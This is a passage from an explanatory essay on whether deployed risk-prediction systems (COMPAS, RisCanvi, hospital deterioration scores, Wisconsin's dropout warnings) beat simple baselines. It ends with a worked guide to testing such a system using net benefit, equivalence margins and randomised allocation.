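The false negative rate is the share of rearrested people whom the method had predicted would not reoffend. The two-feature model's errors differed by race in much the same way as COMPAS's. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) found that even a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition.

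Part of the reason is arithmetic. Let $p$ be a group's rearrest rate and PPV the share of its positive predictions that are right. The definitions of the error rates then imply that

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

Suppose positive predictions are right 60% of the time in two groups, and the model misses 35% of reoffenders in both. If 50% of one group and 40% of the other reoffend, the false positive rates are 43% and 29% respectively. A developer can't equalise all three measures by adding features unless the model becomes perfect or the groups' reoffending rates become equal.

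The arithmetic doesn't show that the recorded rates are fair. Dressel and Farid noted that Black people are almost four times as likely as white people to be arrested for drug offences, so a difference in arrests may partly reflect policing. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk COMPAS label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and 1.72 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, prior offences and seriousness of the charge. Rudin and colleagues think this kind of adjustment can mislead, because COMPAS seems to use age in a way that a standard regression doesn't capture. None of this gives a court a reason to prefer the longer questionnaire, since the disparity is about as large with a two-feature model.

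### How many of the 137 questions enter the score

Dressel and Farid described COMPAS as a model with 137 features. Its vendor, equivant, called this a serious error, saying that the risk score has only six inputs and that most of the 137 items assess a person's needs, such as treatment or job training.

Rudin and colleagues worked through the vendor's documentation, which describes each risk score as a weighted sum of the defendant's current age, age at first arrest and several subscales. Each subscale is itself a score built from a set of questions, such as 12 on work and education or 10 on substance abuse. The general and violent reoffending scores each use 26 questions plus the two ages, but the two sets of questions only partly overlap. About 40 of the questions therefore affect at least one of the two scores, through a handful of inputs.

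COMPAS is closer to Burgess's sum than to a neural network, so its failure to beat a two-feature model is evidence about adding questions and subscales and has little bearing on flexible methods. The vendor's reply also makes the result less surprising, because a score with only six inputs has less of an advantage over one with two.

Holsinger and colleagues defend the long questionnaire by arguing that a probation officer may need to know about someone's drinking or unemployment in order to help, even if the answers hardly improve the forecast. That is a good reason to ask the questions in probation work, but it doesn't justify using the answers in a risk score for a judge. It also makes the questionnaire's value depend on whether people get the help.

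Long questionnaires also create more chances for mistakes than a two-feature score, which anyone can check by hand. Rudin and colleagues found many people in Broward County with long criminal histories and low COMPAS scores. They could not tell whether the low scores were correct or came from data-entry or calculation errors, because the formula is secret.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, COMPAS remains one of the most prominent American risk tools, and its vendor still publishes little about how it works. They cite a review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS, that found AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73. Most tools in use are conventional statistical scores. The only deployed reoffending tool they found that used advanced machine learning was a random forest at Pennsylvania's parole board.

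### When formulas do beat people

The lay people's good result depended on conditions that judges seldom have. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with 645 participants and varied those conditions. Only some participants received feedback after each answer. Some read about five risk factors, while others read about fifteen. The base rate also varied across four sets of cases.

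Repeating the study under its original conditions gave nearly the same result. Participants were right 64% of the time, COMPAS 65%, and a logistic regression fitted by the researchers 68%. When participants received no feedback, their accuracy fell only to 62%.

The gap was much larger for violent reoffending, where only 11% of defendants had a new arrest. COMPAS and the regression were both right 89% of the time, participants with feedback 83%, and participants without it 60%. The participants greatly overestimated the risk, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them the base rate. A forecast that no defendant would reoffend violently would also have been right 89% of the time, so COMPAS was no more accurate than this trivial baseline.

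Ranking is a better test when an outcome is rare. To test ranking, the researchers used two sets of cases scored with the LSI-R, a widely used tool that covers work, substance use and other parts of a person's life. They measured the share of all reoffenders that each method ranked in the riskiest half of its list when participants had fifteen risk factors and no feedback.

| Cases | People | LSI-R | Logistic regression |
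|---|---|---|---|
| Southwestern state, 9% reoffended | 58% | 74% | 80% |
| Midwestern state, 29% reoffended | 57% | 62% | 66% |

Picking half the people at random would have found 50%. The participants did little better, and reading about fifteen factors instead of five hardly helped them. The regression did rank people better with fifteen, so the extra factors contained useful information that a plain regression could use, although the two-feature result from Broward County might lead one to doubt it.

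Dressel and Farid disputed that feedback had made their experiment unrealistic. According to Scientific American, they argued that people who predict crime for a living have experience that online workers lack. But experience may not make up for missing feedback, since judges rarely learn what became of the people in past cases. Lin and colleagues show convincingly that formulas can beat unaided people. Their results also support using a simple formula, because their own regression did at least as well as the established tool in each of these comparisons.

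### Catalonia's prison tool after 15 years

RisCanvi has scored prisoners in Catalonia since 2009. It estimates whether someone will return to prison for a new crime within five years of release. Prison staff use it when they advise on parole, changes in sentence conditions and rehabilitation programmes. The model is a logistic regression with 43 features. Of these, 20 are fixed, such as age at first offence, and 23 can change, such as education.

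In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) aimed to replace RisCanvi's formula using better data. Working out who has reoffended is slow, because a person may return to prison for a crime committed before the first sentence. RisCanvi's developers had therefore relied on only about 1,000 labelled cases. Singh and Castillo wrote a program that applied the legal rules, refined it until its labels matched those of Catalan justice researchers, and used it to label 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019.

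They built a points score from the earlier years' data. Each feature gets a whole number of points, never negative, so an improvement in a prisoner's record can't raise the score. They also fitted CatBoost, a boosted-tree program that outside auditors had recommended in 2024 to replace RisCanvi. They tested everything on the 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% reoffended. The table converts the error rates into numbers per 1,000 people released.

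| Method | Reoffenders flagged, of 290 | Others flagged, of 710 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 71.0% | 50.0% |
| RisCanvi | 46 | 37 | 71.5% | 55.3% |
| New points score | 241 | 305 | 64.6% | 70.0% |
| CatBoost | 255 | 331 | 63.6% | 70.7% |
| Lowest of 78 points scores | 200 | 197 | 71.2% | 70.6% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of reoffenders a method flags and the share of other people it does not flag. The new models have much higher balanced accuracy than RisCanvi. RisCanvi has higher plain accuracy than both the points score and CatBoost, but only slightly higher than flagging nobody.

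Some of this difference comes from the cutoff, since RisCanvi flags about 8% of people and the points score flags 55%. If each model's scores follow bell curves of equal spread among reoffenders and others, moving RisCanvi's cutoff to its best position would raise its balanced accuracy to about 62%, closing roughly half the gap. The same assumption implies an AUC of about 0.67 for RisCanvi and 0.79 for the points score, so the points score also seems to rank people better.

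The comparison between the two new models is fairer because Singh and Castillo fitted both to the same cases. CatBoost's balanced accuracy was only 0.7 points higher than that of the points score. Under the bell-curve assumption, its AUC is about 0.81, so it may rank people slightly better, but this is a small gain for giving up a formula that staff can read. The improvement over RisCanvi seems to have come mostly from fitting the model to ten times as many labelled cases.

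The last row of the table concerns a problem that flat maxima create. The search produced 78 points scores with similar accuracy but quite different weights. Two picked at random agreed on 91% of the people released, and all 78 agreed on about 70%. For the rest, the prediction depends on an arbitrary choice among similarly accurate scores. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest of the 78 scores, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. This flags 108 fewer people who would not reoffend than the single points score does, but misses 41 more who would.

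Whether any of these models is better for Catalonia depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Compared with RisCanvi, the lowest-score rule finds about 154 more reoffenders per 1,000 and wrongly flags about 160 more people. A prison service that considers wrongly delaying someone's parole much worse than missing a reoffender might prefer RisCanvi, or no tool at all.

The study is also limited to one prison system, and reoffenders are overrepresented in its training data. For people released between 2015 and 2018, nobody could yet know who would stay out of prison for five years, so Singh and Castillo included only those who had already reoffended. As a result, 55% of the training cases were reoffenders, compared with 29% in the test year. The points score's gap in false positives between groups was 30 points on the training data but only 2.5 on the test data, so its apparent fairness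 may not last.

RisCanvi remains in use. The 2024 auditors criticised it for missing many reoffenders and for having different false positive rates for Spanish nationals and foreigners. In 2026 a newspaper reported that prosecutors had cited high scores to oppose parole even after prison staff had reviewed and lowered them.

### Six deterioration scores at Yale New Haven

Hospitals use early warning scores to find ward patients who are about to become critically ill. The simplest are points scores such as NEWS, which British doctors designed and a nurse can add up at the bedside. It gives points for the use of extra oxygen and for abnormal breathing rate, oxygen level, temperature, blood pressure, pulse or alertness. NEWS2 is a revised version, and MEWS is an older score of the same type. Companies also sell scores that run inside the hospital's record system and use more data.

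In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Dana Edelson and colleagues (2024) compared three scores that use AI with three that don't, using 362,926 ward encounters at the seven hospitals of the Yale New Haven Health System between 2019 and 2023. They tested how well each score predicted whether a patient would die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. About 4.6% of the encounters included such an event.

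| Score | Type | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| eCART | Commercial, machine learning | 0.895 |
| NEWS2 | Public points score | 0.831 |
| NEWS | Public points score | 0.829 |
| Rothman Index | Commercial | 0.828 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Commercial | 0.808 |
| MEWS | Public points score | 0.757 |

eCART was clearly the best. With so many patients, chance can't explain a lead of 0.064 over NEWS2, and the lead made a practical difference. Edelson and colleagues set each score's cutoff to catch the same share of deteriorating patients as NEWS does at its medium-risk level. At those cutoffs, 17.3% of eCART's alerts were right, compared with 6.3% for the Epic index. Nurses would have to answer about six eCART alerts for each patient who deteriorated, and about 16 from Epic.

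Neither of the other two commercial scores beat NEWS, a sum of seven bedside observations. The Rothman Index tied with NEWS, and the Epic index did worse. The Epic index beat only MEWS among the points scores, by 0.051.

eCART's success is good evidence that a complex model can be worth having on a hospital ward, where records are plentiful and the outcome is only hours away. It's less clear that its flexible form deserves the credit. eCART also uses laboratory results, which NEWS leaves out, and the study did not include a small regression with eCART's inputs. Edelson also has a financial interest in AgileMD, the company that sells eCART. A buyer therefore has reason to want a repeat by people without such an interest, although the large sample and the use of hospitals outside eCART's home institution make the result hard to dismiss. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared eCART for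 sale as a medical device in 2024.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Since 2012, Wisconsin's education department has used its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) to estimate each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. DEWS uses more than 40 features, including test scores, attendance, race, family income and facts about the school. It combines several flexible models, including random forests and boosted trees, which the department refits every year. Counsellors see each pupil labelled as low, moderate or high risk, and about 11% of pupils are labelled high risk.

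Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, followed about 215,000 pupils whom the system had scored in eighth grade. The system ranked them well, with nearly 97% of those labelled low risk graduating on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high risk. Its AUC was 0.80, below the 0.86 its developer had estimated before statewide use.

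The predicted probabilities of graduating were too low, especially for white pupils. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, the estimate was about 35% for white pupils and about 60% for non-white pupils. A school that helped pupils in order of predicted risk would therefore have helped white pupils before non-white pupils at the same actual risk.

An accurate risk ranking helps pupils only if schools use it well. To test whether they did, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just above and just below the cutoff for the high-risk label. These pupils are nearly identical on average, so any difference in their graduation rates should come from the label and the school's response to it. The high-risk label appeared to raise the graduation rate by about 5 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from −2 to 12. Being labelled moderate rather than low risk appeared to raise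 it by about 2 points, with an interval from −3 to 7.

These estimates are consistent with the programme being either valuable or useless. They apply only to pupils near a cutoff, in districts that logged in to the system. They measure the effect of one label rather than another, and the effect of having DEWS at all could be larger or smaller. An earlier randomised trial of a warning system in 73 schools found slightly less chronic absence after a year, but no effect on suspensions or low grades.

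**Targeting schools.** Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual predictions. They trained two boosted-tree models on about 160,000 pupils and tested them on 40,000 others. One model used all the features, while the other used only facts about the school and district, such as size, spending and local income, so it gave classmates the same score. Among the 11% of pupils each model ranked as most at risk, 61% graduated on time for the full model and 68% for the school and district model.

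They argue that this gap does not matter. Suppose extra help raises the chance of graduating by 5 percentage points for any pupil whose chance was not already above 95%. Helping 1,000 pupils from either list then produces 50 more graduates. The model with school data is cheaper, needs no personal records and is easier to explain to parents. It also suggests measures that a state can apply only to whole schools, such as smaller classes.

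The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption. Without help, about 390 of 1,000 pupils on the individual list would fail to graduate on time, compared with 320 of 1,000 on the school list. If help instead enables one in eight of these pupils to graduate on time, the individual list yields 49 extra graduates and the school list 40. Perdomo and colleagues found no sign that the effect differed between groups of pupils, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a difference. They also suggest, though nobody has measured it, that pupils on the school list may respond better to help because they have better attendance and test scores.

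Targeting schools also misses struggling pupils in successful schools. About 10% of pupils had a predicted chance of graduating below 90% under the individual model but were outside the school model's high-risk group. Perdomo and colleagues expect staff in successful schools to have more time for these pupils.

The result depends heavily on conditions in Wisconsin, where poverty and dropout are concentrated in a few urban districts. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of its dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues think the finding may hold in Minnesota or Illinois but warn against applying it to places such as New York City. Where rich and poor pupils attend the same schools, facts about the school would be much less informative about each pupil.

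The school model uses simpler data, but it is still a set of boosted trees. A district could try an even simpler method and rank its schools by last year's graduation rate. Wisconsin continued to support DEWS. By 2023 its education department had added training for districts, and about two-thirds of districts were logging in each year.

### When acting on a score changes the outcome

Each of these evaluations compares predictions with outcomes that officials may have changed by acting on the predictions. If the action works, an accurate prediction will look wrong. Suppose a school has 1,000 pupils and a model correctly identifies 100 with a 40% chance of dropping out, while the other 900 have a 5% chance. Without any help, 85 pupils would drop out, and this two-level score would have an AUC of 0.70. If the school tutors the 100 and halves their risk, only 65 pupils drop out and the AUC falls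 to 0.61, even though the model is as good as before and the school used its predictions well.

This can distort a comparison with a simple baseline. The tutored pupils are those the deployed model ranked highest, so tutoring reduces that model's measured accuracy most. A baseline that ranks other pupils highest will lose less accuracy and may appear to be better. Refitting the model on these records would also lead it to rate pupils like the 100 as fairly safe, and it might stop recommending them for tutoring.

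In Wisconsin the distortion was probably small. If the high-risk label raised graduation by 5 points, a rough calculation from the three risk groups suggests that it lowered the measured AUC by about 0.02. So the fall from 0.86 to 0.80 must also have other causes, such as population drift or an optimistic first estimate.

Staff responses to a score can also make it look more accurate than it is. The outcome measured at Yale New Haven included transfer to intensive care, which doctors decide. If a doctor transfers a patient because of a high score, the prediction counts as correct even if the patient would have recovered on the ward. Parole officers may likewise watch people rated high-risk more closely and so discover more violations. An evaluator needs to know which scores staff could see, and how they responded, before comparing those scores with one that nobody used.

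### Missing outcomes and closed formulas

Evaluations in courts also face the problem of selective labels, because nobody learns whether a defendant whom a judge kept in jail would have reoffended if released. *FADE* (2021) tries to estimate what rearrests would have been if Broward County had released every defendant before trial. A logistic regression using two age-band features and the number of prior arrests had an estimated squared error of 0.22, compared with 0.24 for COMPAS. This agrees with the simpler comparisons. But such estimates assume that the records include everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the example of a gang tattoo, which a judge can see but which is missing from the data.

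The same problem makes it hard to say whether tools improve on judges. Judges also often ignore the tools' advice, so even accurate advice can have little effect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

Finally, what outside researchers can test depends on the data and models they can obtain. Rudin and colleagues had no answers to the 22 COMPAS questions on work, education and substance abuse, so they could not recompute any scores. They also could not settle whether age enters the formula as the vendor describes. Singh and Castillo could rebuild and test RisCanvi's predictions because the Catalan justice department owns the records and gives them to researchers on request. Wisconsin's education department gave Perdomo and colleagues both its data and its models. Researchers have spent years on one set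 of public records from Broward County, partly because few other courts make their scores and outcomes available.

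## How to test a deployed system against simple baselines

An institution that runs a risk model can usually test whether a simpler method would do as well, because it has data that outside researchers lack, including the scores, the records behind them and, after a while, the outcomes. The work is mostly counting, but the tester has to make several choices before seeing any results, because choices made afterwards tend to favour whichever method somebody hoped would win.

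### Fixing the decision

The tester first writes down who gets a score, on what date, what the institution will do for the people it selects, and how many it can select. If capacity limits selection, as in the school with forty tutoring places, the tester compares the forty people each method ranks highest. If selection depends on a person's level of risk, as in cancer surgery, the tester compares the methods at a risk threshold, which must be based on the harms involved.

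Van Calster and colleagues object to choosing the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity (the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags) and specificity (the share of people without the outcome whom it does not flag). This treats the two as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine. Discussions with clinicians from different countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40% for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. At 5%, a surgeon accepts up to 19 unnecessarily extensive operations for each necessary one, compared with up to 1.5 at 40%. When clinicians disagree this much, a tester can report results at several thresholds, provided everyone agrees on the range first.

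### Choosing the baselines

The list of baselines should include the trivial ones, a small regression, the rule that the system replaced or would replace, and a rule built by someone who knows the field. The existing rule matters most to the institution, which will keep using that rule if it doesn't buy a new system. The tester should score the existing rule both as written and as staff applied it, including any exceptions they made.

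Experienced staff can supply the expert's rule in an afternoon, and comparing the model with it guards against the kind of mistake that made a complex model look good at predicting children's height. Wolfrath and colleagues call a baseline strong if a practitioner can read it directly, someone has tuned it for the task (adding curves or interactions where the data support them), and the measures used to judge it include one of practical usefulness.

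*Longitudinal DLQI trajectory patterns and early risk updating in telepharmacy-monitored psoriasis* (Mercadal-Orfila, Salvador-Pareja and colleagues, 2026) compares such a range of methods, from a one-line rule to four tree ensembles. Spanish hospital pharmacies had asked psoriasis patients to rate, from 0 to 30, how much the disease affected their lives. Seven methods predicted which of 168 patients would improve by at least 4 points in six months, using the same 100 random splits of the data. A logistic regression on the starting score alone had an average AUC of 0.923, compared with 0.903 for XGBoost.

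The simple model did so well partly because of how the researchers defined the outcome. A patient who starts at 3 cannot improve by 4 points, so the starting score alone determines the outcome for some patients. Without the one-feature baseline, an AUC of 0.903 would have looked like an achievement of the algorithm. For a different outcome, having almost no remaining effect of the disease at six months, the starting score had an AUC of only 0.641. Asking patients again after one month and using that score raised the AUC to 0.753.

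### The same people, date and outcome

Every method has to predict the same outcome for the same people, using only what staff knew on the date of the decision. Old databases make this difficult because clerks update fields and add late entries, and either can leak later information into the test.

*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compares a language model with intensive care specialists at predicting a loss of blood flow that can follow a brain haemorrhage. In some patients the complication may have begun before the last of the data came in, so the researchers repeated the analysis without those whose complication had started by the cut-off (day 3 for one set of predictions and day 5 for another). The model gave exact probabilities, while the doctors picked one of four ranges. This puts the doctors at a disadvantage, because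 two patients in the same range are tied, and a tie counts as only half a correct ranking in the AUC. A tester can remove that disadvantage by sorting the model's estimates into the same four ranges.

If a system returns no score for someone with an incomplete record, the institution still has to decide about that person, so the test should include whatever staff would do instead. Otherwise the system can look accurate because the hard cases were left out.

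### Later cases, another site and enough of both

The tester should then freeze every method and apply it to later cases, leaving a gap after the development data as long as the outcome takes to arrive. Testing at a second site is worthwhile even if the institution has no plans to expand. The heart disease transformer looked slightly better than logistic regression in Cleveland but did worse elsewhere.

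Riley warns in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* that many external validation studies are too small to give reliable answers, and advises calculating the number of cases needed for each model and setting. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* reports an example in which a test of a model with an expected AUC of 0.77 needed 347 people to estimate the AUC to within 0.05 either way, and 949 to estimate reasonably well whether the model's probabilities were too extreme or not extreme enough. Those numbers are for judging one model. An AUC known only to lie between 0.72 and 0.82 is too imprecise to distinguish most complex models from simple baselines.

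### What to report

Van Calster and colleagues recommend the AUC, a plot of estimated against observed risk, a measure of usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot showing how the estimates are spread among people with and without the outcome. They advise against accuracy and the F1 score because, for most thresholds, a model with wrong probabilities can beat the correct model on either measure.

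Evaluators should also report the calibration plot and error rates separately for each group the institution has a duty to treat fairly, for both the system and the baselines. If the simple rule has the same gap between groups, complexity isn't the cause. If the simple rule's gap is smaller, the institution should know that using the complex system means accepting a larger one.

Managers can most easily act on results given as counts at the threshold in use. For example, *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* reports the consequences per 1,000 patients at thresholds of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 30%.

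### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a housing agency has 10,000 tenants and enough staff to offer help to 1,000 of them. A tester compares a vendor's model with a points rule designed by caseworkers, using data from a year in which nobody received help and 1,000 tenants faced eviction. Each method ranks all 10,000 tenants, and the tester checks the top 1,000 on each list. The model's list includes 350 of the tenants who faced eviction, and the rule's list includes 330. A random selection of 1,000 tenants would include about 100.

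| Tenants who faced eviction | On the rule's list | Not on the rule's list |
|---|---|---|
| On the model's list | 290 | 60 |
| Not on the model's list | 40 | 610 |

The 290 tenants whom both methods found and the 610 whom both missed carry no information about which method is better. The difference of 20 comes entirely from the other 100. If $b$ is the number found only by the model, $c$ the number found only by the rule, and $n$ the number of tenants, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

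$$(b-c) \pm 1.96\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

This gives 20 ± 19.6, or roughly 0 to 40. Ignoring the pairing and treating 350 and 330 as results from two separate groups of 1,000 evictions would give a wider interval, about −22 to 62. To get the narrower interval, the tester needs both methods' predictions for each person, so a vendor's totals are not enough.

The formula assumes that tenants are independent, but they may not be, since a landlord who sells a building can evict everyone in it. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) shows how to allow for such clusters. In this example, the tester would subtract the number of evictions the rule found from the number the model found in each building, then measure how much those differences vary between buildings. If clustering doubled the variance, the interval would widen to about −8 to 48. Results for small groups are also uncertain.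 In a group of 1,000 tenants, the methods might disagree about ten evictions, with the model finding six and the rule finding the other four, and the interval would be about −4 to 8.

If the model costs $200,000 a year more than the rule, each of the 20 additional tenants it finds costs $10,000. At the upper end of the interval, each costs $5,000, and at the lower end the model finds almost no additional tenants. Finding a tenant may not prevent an eviction, and the Wisconsin dropout warnings show how large the gap between identifying people at risk and helping them can be. If help prevents eviction for one in five of the tenants found, the 20 additional finds prevent four evictions, at $50,000 each.

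### Net benefit

Counting finds is enough when both lists have the same length. When one method flags more people than the other, the tester needs a way to set extra finds against extra false alarms. Net benefit does this with the threshold probability $p$, the lowest risk at which the institution would want to act:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$TP$ is the number of people flagged who have the outcome, and $FP$ is the number flagged who don't. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare $p/(1-p)$ to an exchange rate because it puts false positives on the same scale as true positives. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding 7 people with the outcome in every 100, with no false positives.

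Suppose the housing agency thinks that finding one tenant who needs help justifies wasting up to four places on tenants who don't. Its threshold is then 20%, and each false alarm cancels a quarter of the benefit of finding one tenant who needs help.

| Method | Found | False alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's model | 350 | 650 | 0.01875 |
| Points rule | 330 | 670 | 0.01625 |
| Help nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
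| Help everybody, if it could | 1,000 | 9,000 | −0.125 |

The model leads the rule by 0.0025, equivalent to 25 more finds among 10,000 tenants. It makes 20 more finds, and wasting 20 fewer places counts as another 5. The comparison assumes that everyone on each list has a risk of at least 20%. If people at the bottom of a list have a lower risk, the agency would do better to leave those places empty.

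Vickers and colleagues also describe how to subtract the burden of using the model. The evaluator estimates the most people it would be worth scoring with a perfect model to find one case, then deducts one divided by that number. The vendor's model costs an extra $20 per tenant. If the agency would pay up to $4,000 to find one case, it would score at most 200 tenants per case, so the deduction is 1/200, or 0.005, which is twice the model's lead. The model breaks even if finding a case is worth $8,000.

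A model with a high AUC, such as ADNEX, can have only a slightly higher net benefit than a rule that ignores every feature. At the 10% threshold, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 benign ones, which gives a net benefit of 0.443. Operating extensively on every woman would have given 0.428. The difference is equivalent to treating 1.4 more cancers per 100 women, or to avoiding about 13 unnecessarily extensive operations per 100 without missing more cancers. Vickers and colleagues recommend reporting the second figure when the usual practice is to treat everybody. That figure also explains why surgeons might value the model.

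### Superiority, equivalence and the margin

A superiority test checks whether one method is better than another by any amount. An equivalence test checks whether the difference between them is smaller than a margin, set in advance, below which differences are too small to matter. A non-inferiority test checks only that one method is not worse than another by the margin or more. Hong and colleagues recommend non-inferiority tests for a candidate with advantages that accuracy doesn't capture, such as being cheaper or easier to understand, as simple models often are. For example, *Prediction of early postoperative complications and transfusion risk* tests whether a compact model for older surgical patients is non-inferior to a complex one.

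*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends declaring the margin before running anything, calculating the 95% interval for the difference, and claiming equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides.

The housing agency can calculate its margin from the model's price. If it values each additional tenant found at $4,000, the model must find 50 more tenants a year than the rule to justify its $200,000 price. The interval of 0 to 40 lies entirely between −50 and 50, so the agency can treat the two methods as equivalent for its purposes and keep the rule. If it values each additional tenant found at $10,000, the margin is 20, which is in the middle of the interval, so the test doesn't show whether the model justifies its price.

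With the margin of 50, the model is narrowly statistically superior to the rule, and the rule is also non-inferior to the model. Ganju and Rom (2017), in *Non-inferiority versus superiority drug claims*, discuss the same situation in drug trials, where a new drug may be called superior even though it beats the old one by less than the margin. They want researchers to distinguish statistical superiority from superiority that matters to patients. The same distinction applies to a vendor's claim of a "significant improvement".

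### Why 78 patients could not settle it

Failing to find a difference between two methods doesn't prove they are equal, though people often treat it as proof. *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery* (Juković, Stošić and colleagues, 2026) shows why. It compared six methods on 78 patients in Novi Sad, Serbia, who had undergone surgery for a slow bleed around the brain. The AUCs ran from 0.870 for a random forest to 0.885 for XGBoost, with logistic regression at 0.881, and no difference was statistically significant.

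The study had low statistical power. Juković and colleagues calculate that it had an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between the best and worst methods only if that difference was at least 0.031, twice the observed spread. They conclude that the lack of evidence for a difference does not show that the methods are equivalent.

The study's evidence was even weaker for boosting against logistic regression, the comparison of most interest here. The reported p-value of 0.901 for a difference of 0.004 implies a 95% interval of very roughly −0.06 to 0.07, so boosting could be much better or much worse. Juković and colleagues still prefer logistic regression for routine use because it is simple and doctors can read it. Those are sensible reasons to choose it when the data don't show which method predicts better, but another hospital shouldn't cite the study as proof that the methods predict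 equally well.

The housing example has a milder form of the same problem. If the model's true lead is 20 finds per 10,000 tenants, a test of that size would detect it only about half the time. For 80% power, the agency would need records on about 19,000 tenants, which would take roughly two years to collect.

Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, think that waiting for significance is a mistake, because somebody has to decide what to do for the next patient, and the best choice is the option with the highest expected benefit, however uncertain its lead. Their example is a model for deciding which men need a prostate biopsy, tested on 600 men. At a threshold of 10%, it would avoid about 9 biopsies per 100 men, yet its lead in net benefit over biopsying everyone just misses significance. Telling two such models apart at that threshold could take 10,000 to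 12,000 patients. They think uncertainty should guide whether to collect more data, but should not delay using the better option in the meantime.

The argument is sound if the estimate is unbiased and the calculation includes every cost. On that basis, the housing agency should buy the model if it values a find at more than $8,000, even though the interval nearly reaches zero. But the agency should also consider how easily it could reverse the decision. It could reasonably rely on the best estimate to buy a subscription that it can cancel after a year. Before signing a five-year contract, it would be wise to run the model silently on another year of tenants.

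### Weak baselines and lucky ones

Vendors have an incentive to choose a weak baseline, but critics of a system can also cheat, by trying many baselines and reporting only the best. Suppose someone tests 20 equally good points rules on the agency's 10,000 tenants. If chance moves each rule's result by about 10 finds, independently of the others, the luckiest rule will look about 19 finds better than it is, which would erase nearly all of the model's lead. Real rules share features, so the effect would be smaller. The remedy for both sides is to submit a final version before the test and change nothing afterwards.

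### When the system has already changed the outcomes

If staff have been acting on a system's scores, the cleanest way to avoid distorted outcomes is to test the system on records from before it went live, though these may be old. A system not yet in use can run with its scores hidden from staff while the existing practice continues.

If a system is already in use, the agency can test it by allocating some of its help at random. Suppose the model's list and the rule's list share 800 names, and each has 200 tenants who aren't on the other. The agency helps all 800 shared tenants, then uses a lottery to fill its remaining 200 places, choosing 100 tenants from each group of 200. The outcomes of the 800 don't affect the comparison, because both methods chose them. Among the tenants who lost the lottery, we would expect about 30 of the 100 from the model's list and about 20 of the 100 from the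 rule's to face eviction. Scaled up to 200 tenants in each group, the difference is again 20, with an interval of about −4 to 44.

The test loses little precision, and everyone who would have been certain of help under both methods still gets it. Comparing lottery winners with losers also gives the agency some evidence of whether its help prevents evictions. A lottery is harder to defend where withholding help could be fatal, as with sepsis, so a hospital would have to rely on a silent run or older records.

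### Language-model systems that change with each version

A system that uses a language model to read case notes is harder to test than a points rule. Its supplier may replace the underlying model several times a year, but the outcome it predicts isn't known for a year or more. By the time the agency knows how well a version predicted, that version may no longer be available.

The agency can deal with much of this by keeping an archive of past cases, with the notes as they stood on the decision date and the outcomes that followed. Before a new version scores anyone, the agency runs it on the archive and checks that it is not worse than the old version by more than a preset margin and still beats the baseline by enough to justify its cost. A change to the prompt, the documents the system retrieves or its settings counts as a new version, since any of these can alter the scores. If the same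 notes can produce different scores on different runs, the tester should run each case several times and report how often a tenant moves on or off the list.

The points rule is especially useful here because it stays the same. If the rule and the language-model system both get worse in a given year, the tenants or the records have probably changed. If only the system gets worse, the new version is the more likely cause. Calibration also needs checking each time, because a new version that gives higher probabilities would put far more people over a fixed threshold.

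A newer language model tested on archived cases may have been trained on text written after the decision date, which can include news of a factory closure or, for public figures and companies, the outcome itself. Repeated testing on the same cases also lets a supplier tune its system to them. The agency should keep the archive private, add new cases every year, and give most weight to outcomes that occurred after the model's training data ended.

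### Aims other than accuracy

An institution may want a method that staff can explain, people can challenge, needs little private information or is hard to manipulate. Only some of these aims favour simple models. For example, a published points rule is easy to explain but may also be easy to manipulate.

Stability is another such aim, and testers seldom measure it. Hu and colleagues point out that redeveloping a model on a different sample of the same size can greatly change a person's prediction, even when overall performance hardly changes. A tester can refit each method on random resamples of the development data and count how many of the 1,000 listed tenants are replaced each time.

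The easiest way to handle such aims is to write them down as conditions before the test. The agency might require that caseworkers can give any tenant the reasons for a decision, and then choose the method with the highest net benefit among those that qualify. If it sets the requirement after seeing the results, nobody can tell whether the requirement reflects a real need or a preference for one of the methods.

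### The case against making simplicity the default

Hu and colleagues reject any default, including a rule that institutions should use the simple model unless the complex one is shown to perform better. No method is best for all data, and the right choice depends on the number of cases, the noise in the records, and whether the relationships are curved or the variables interact.

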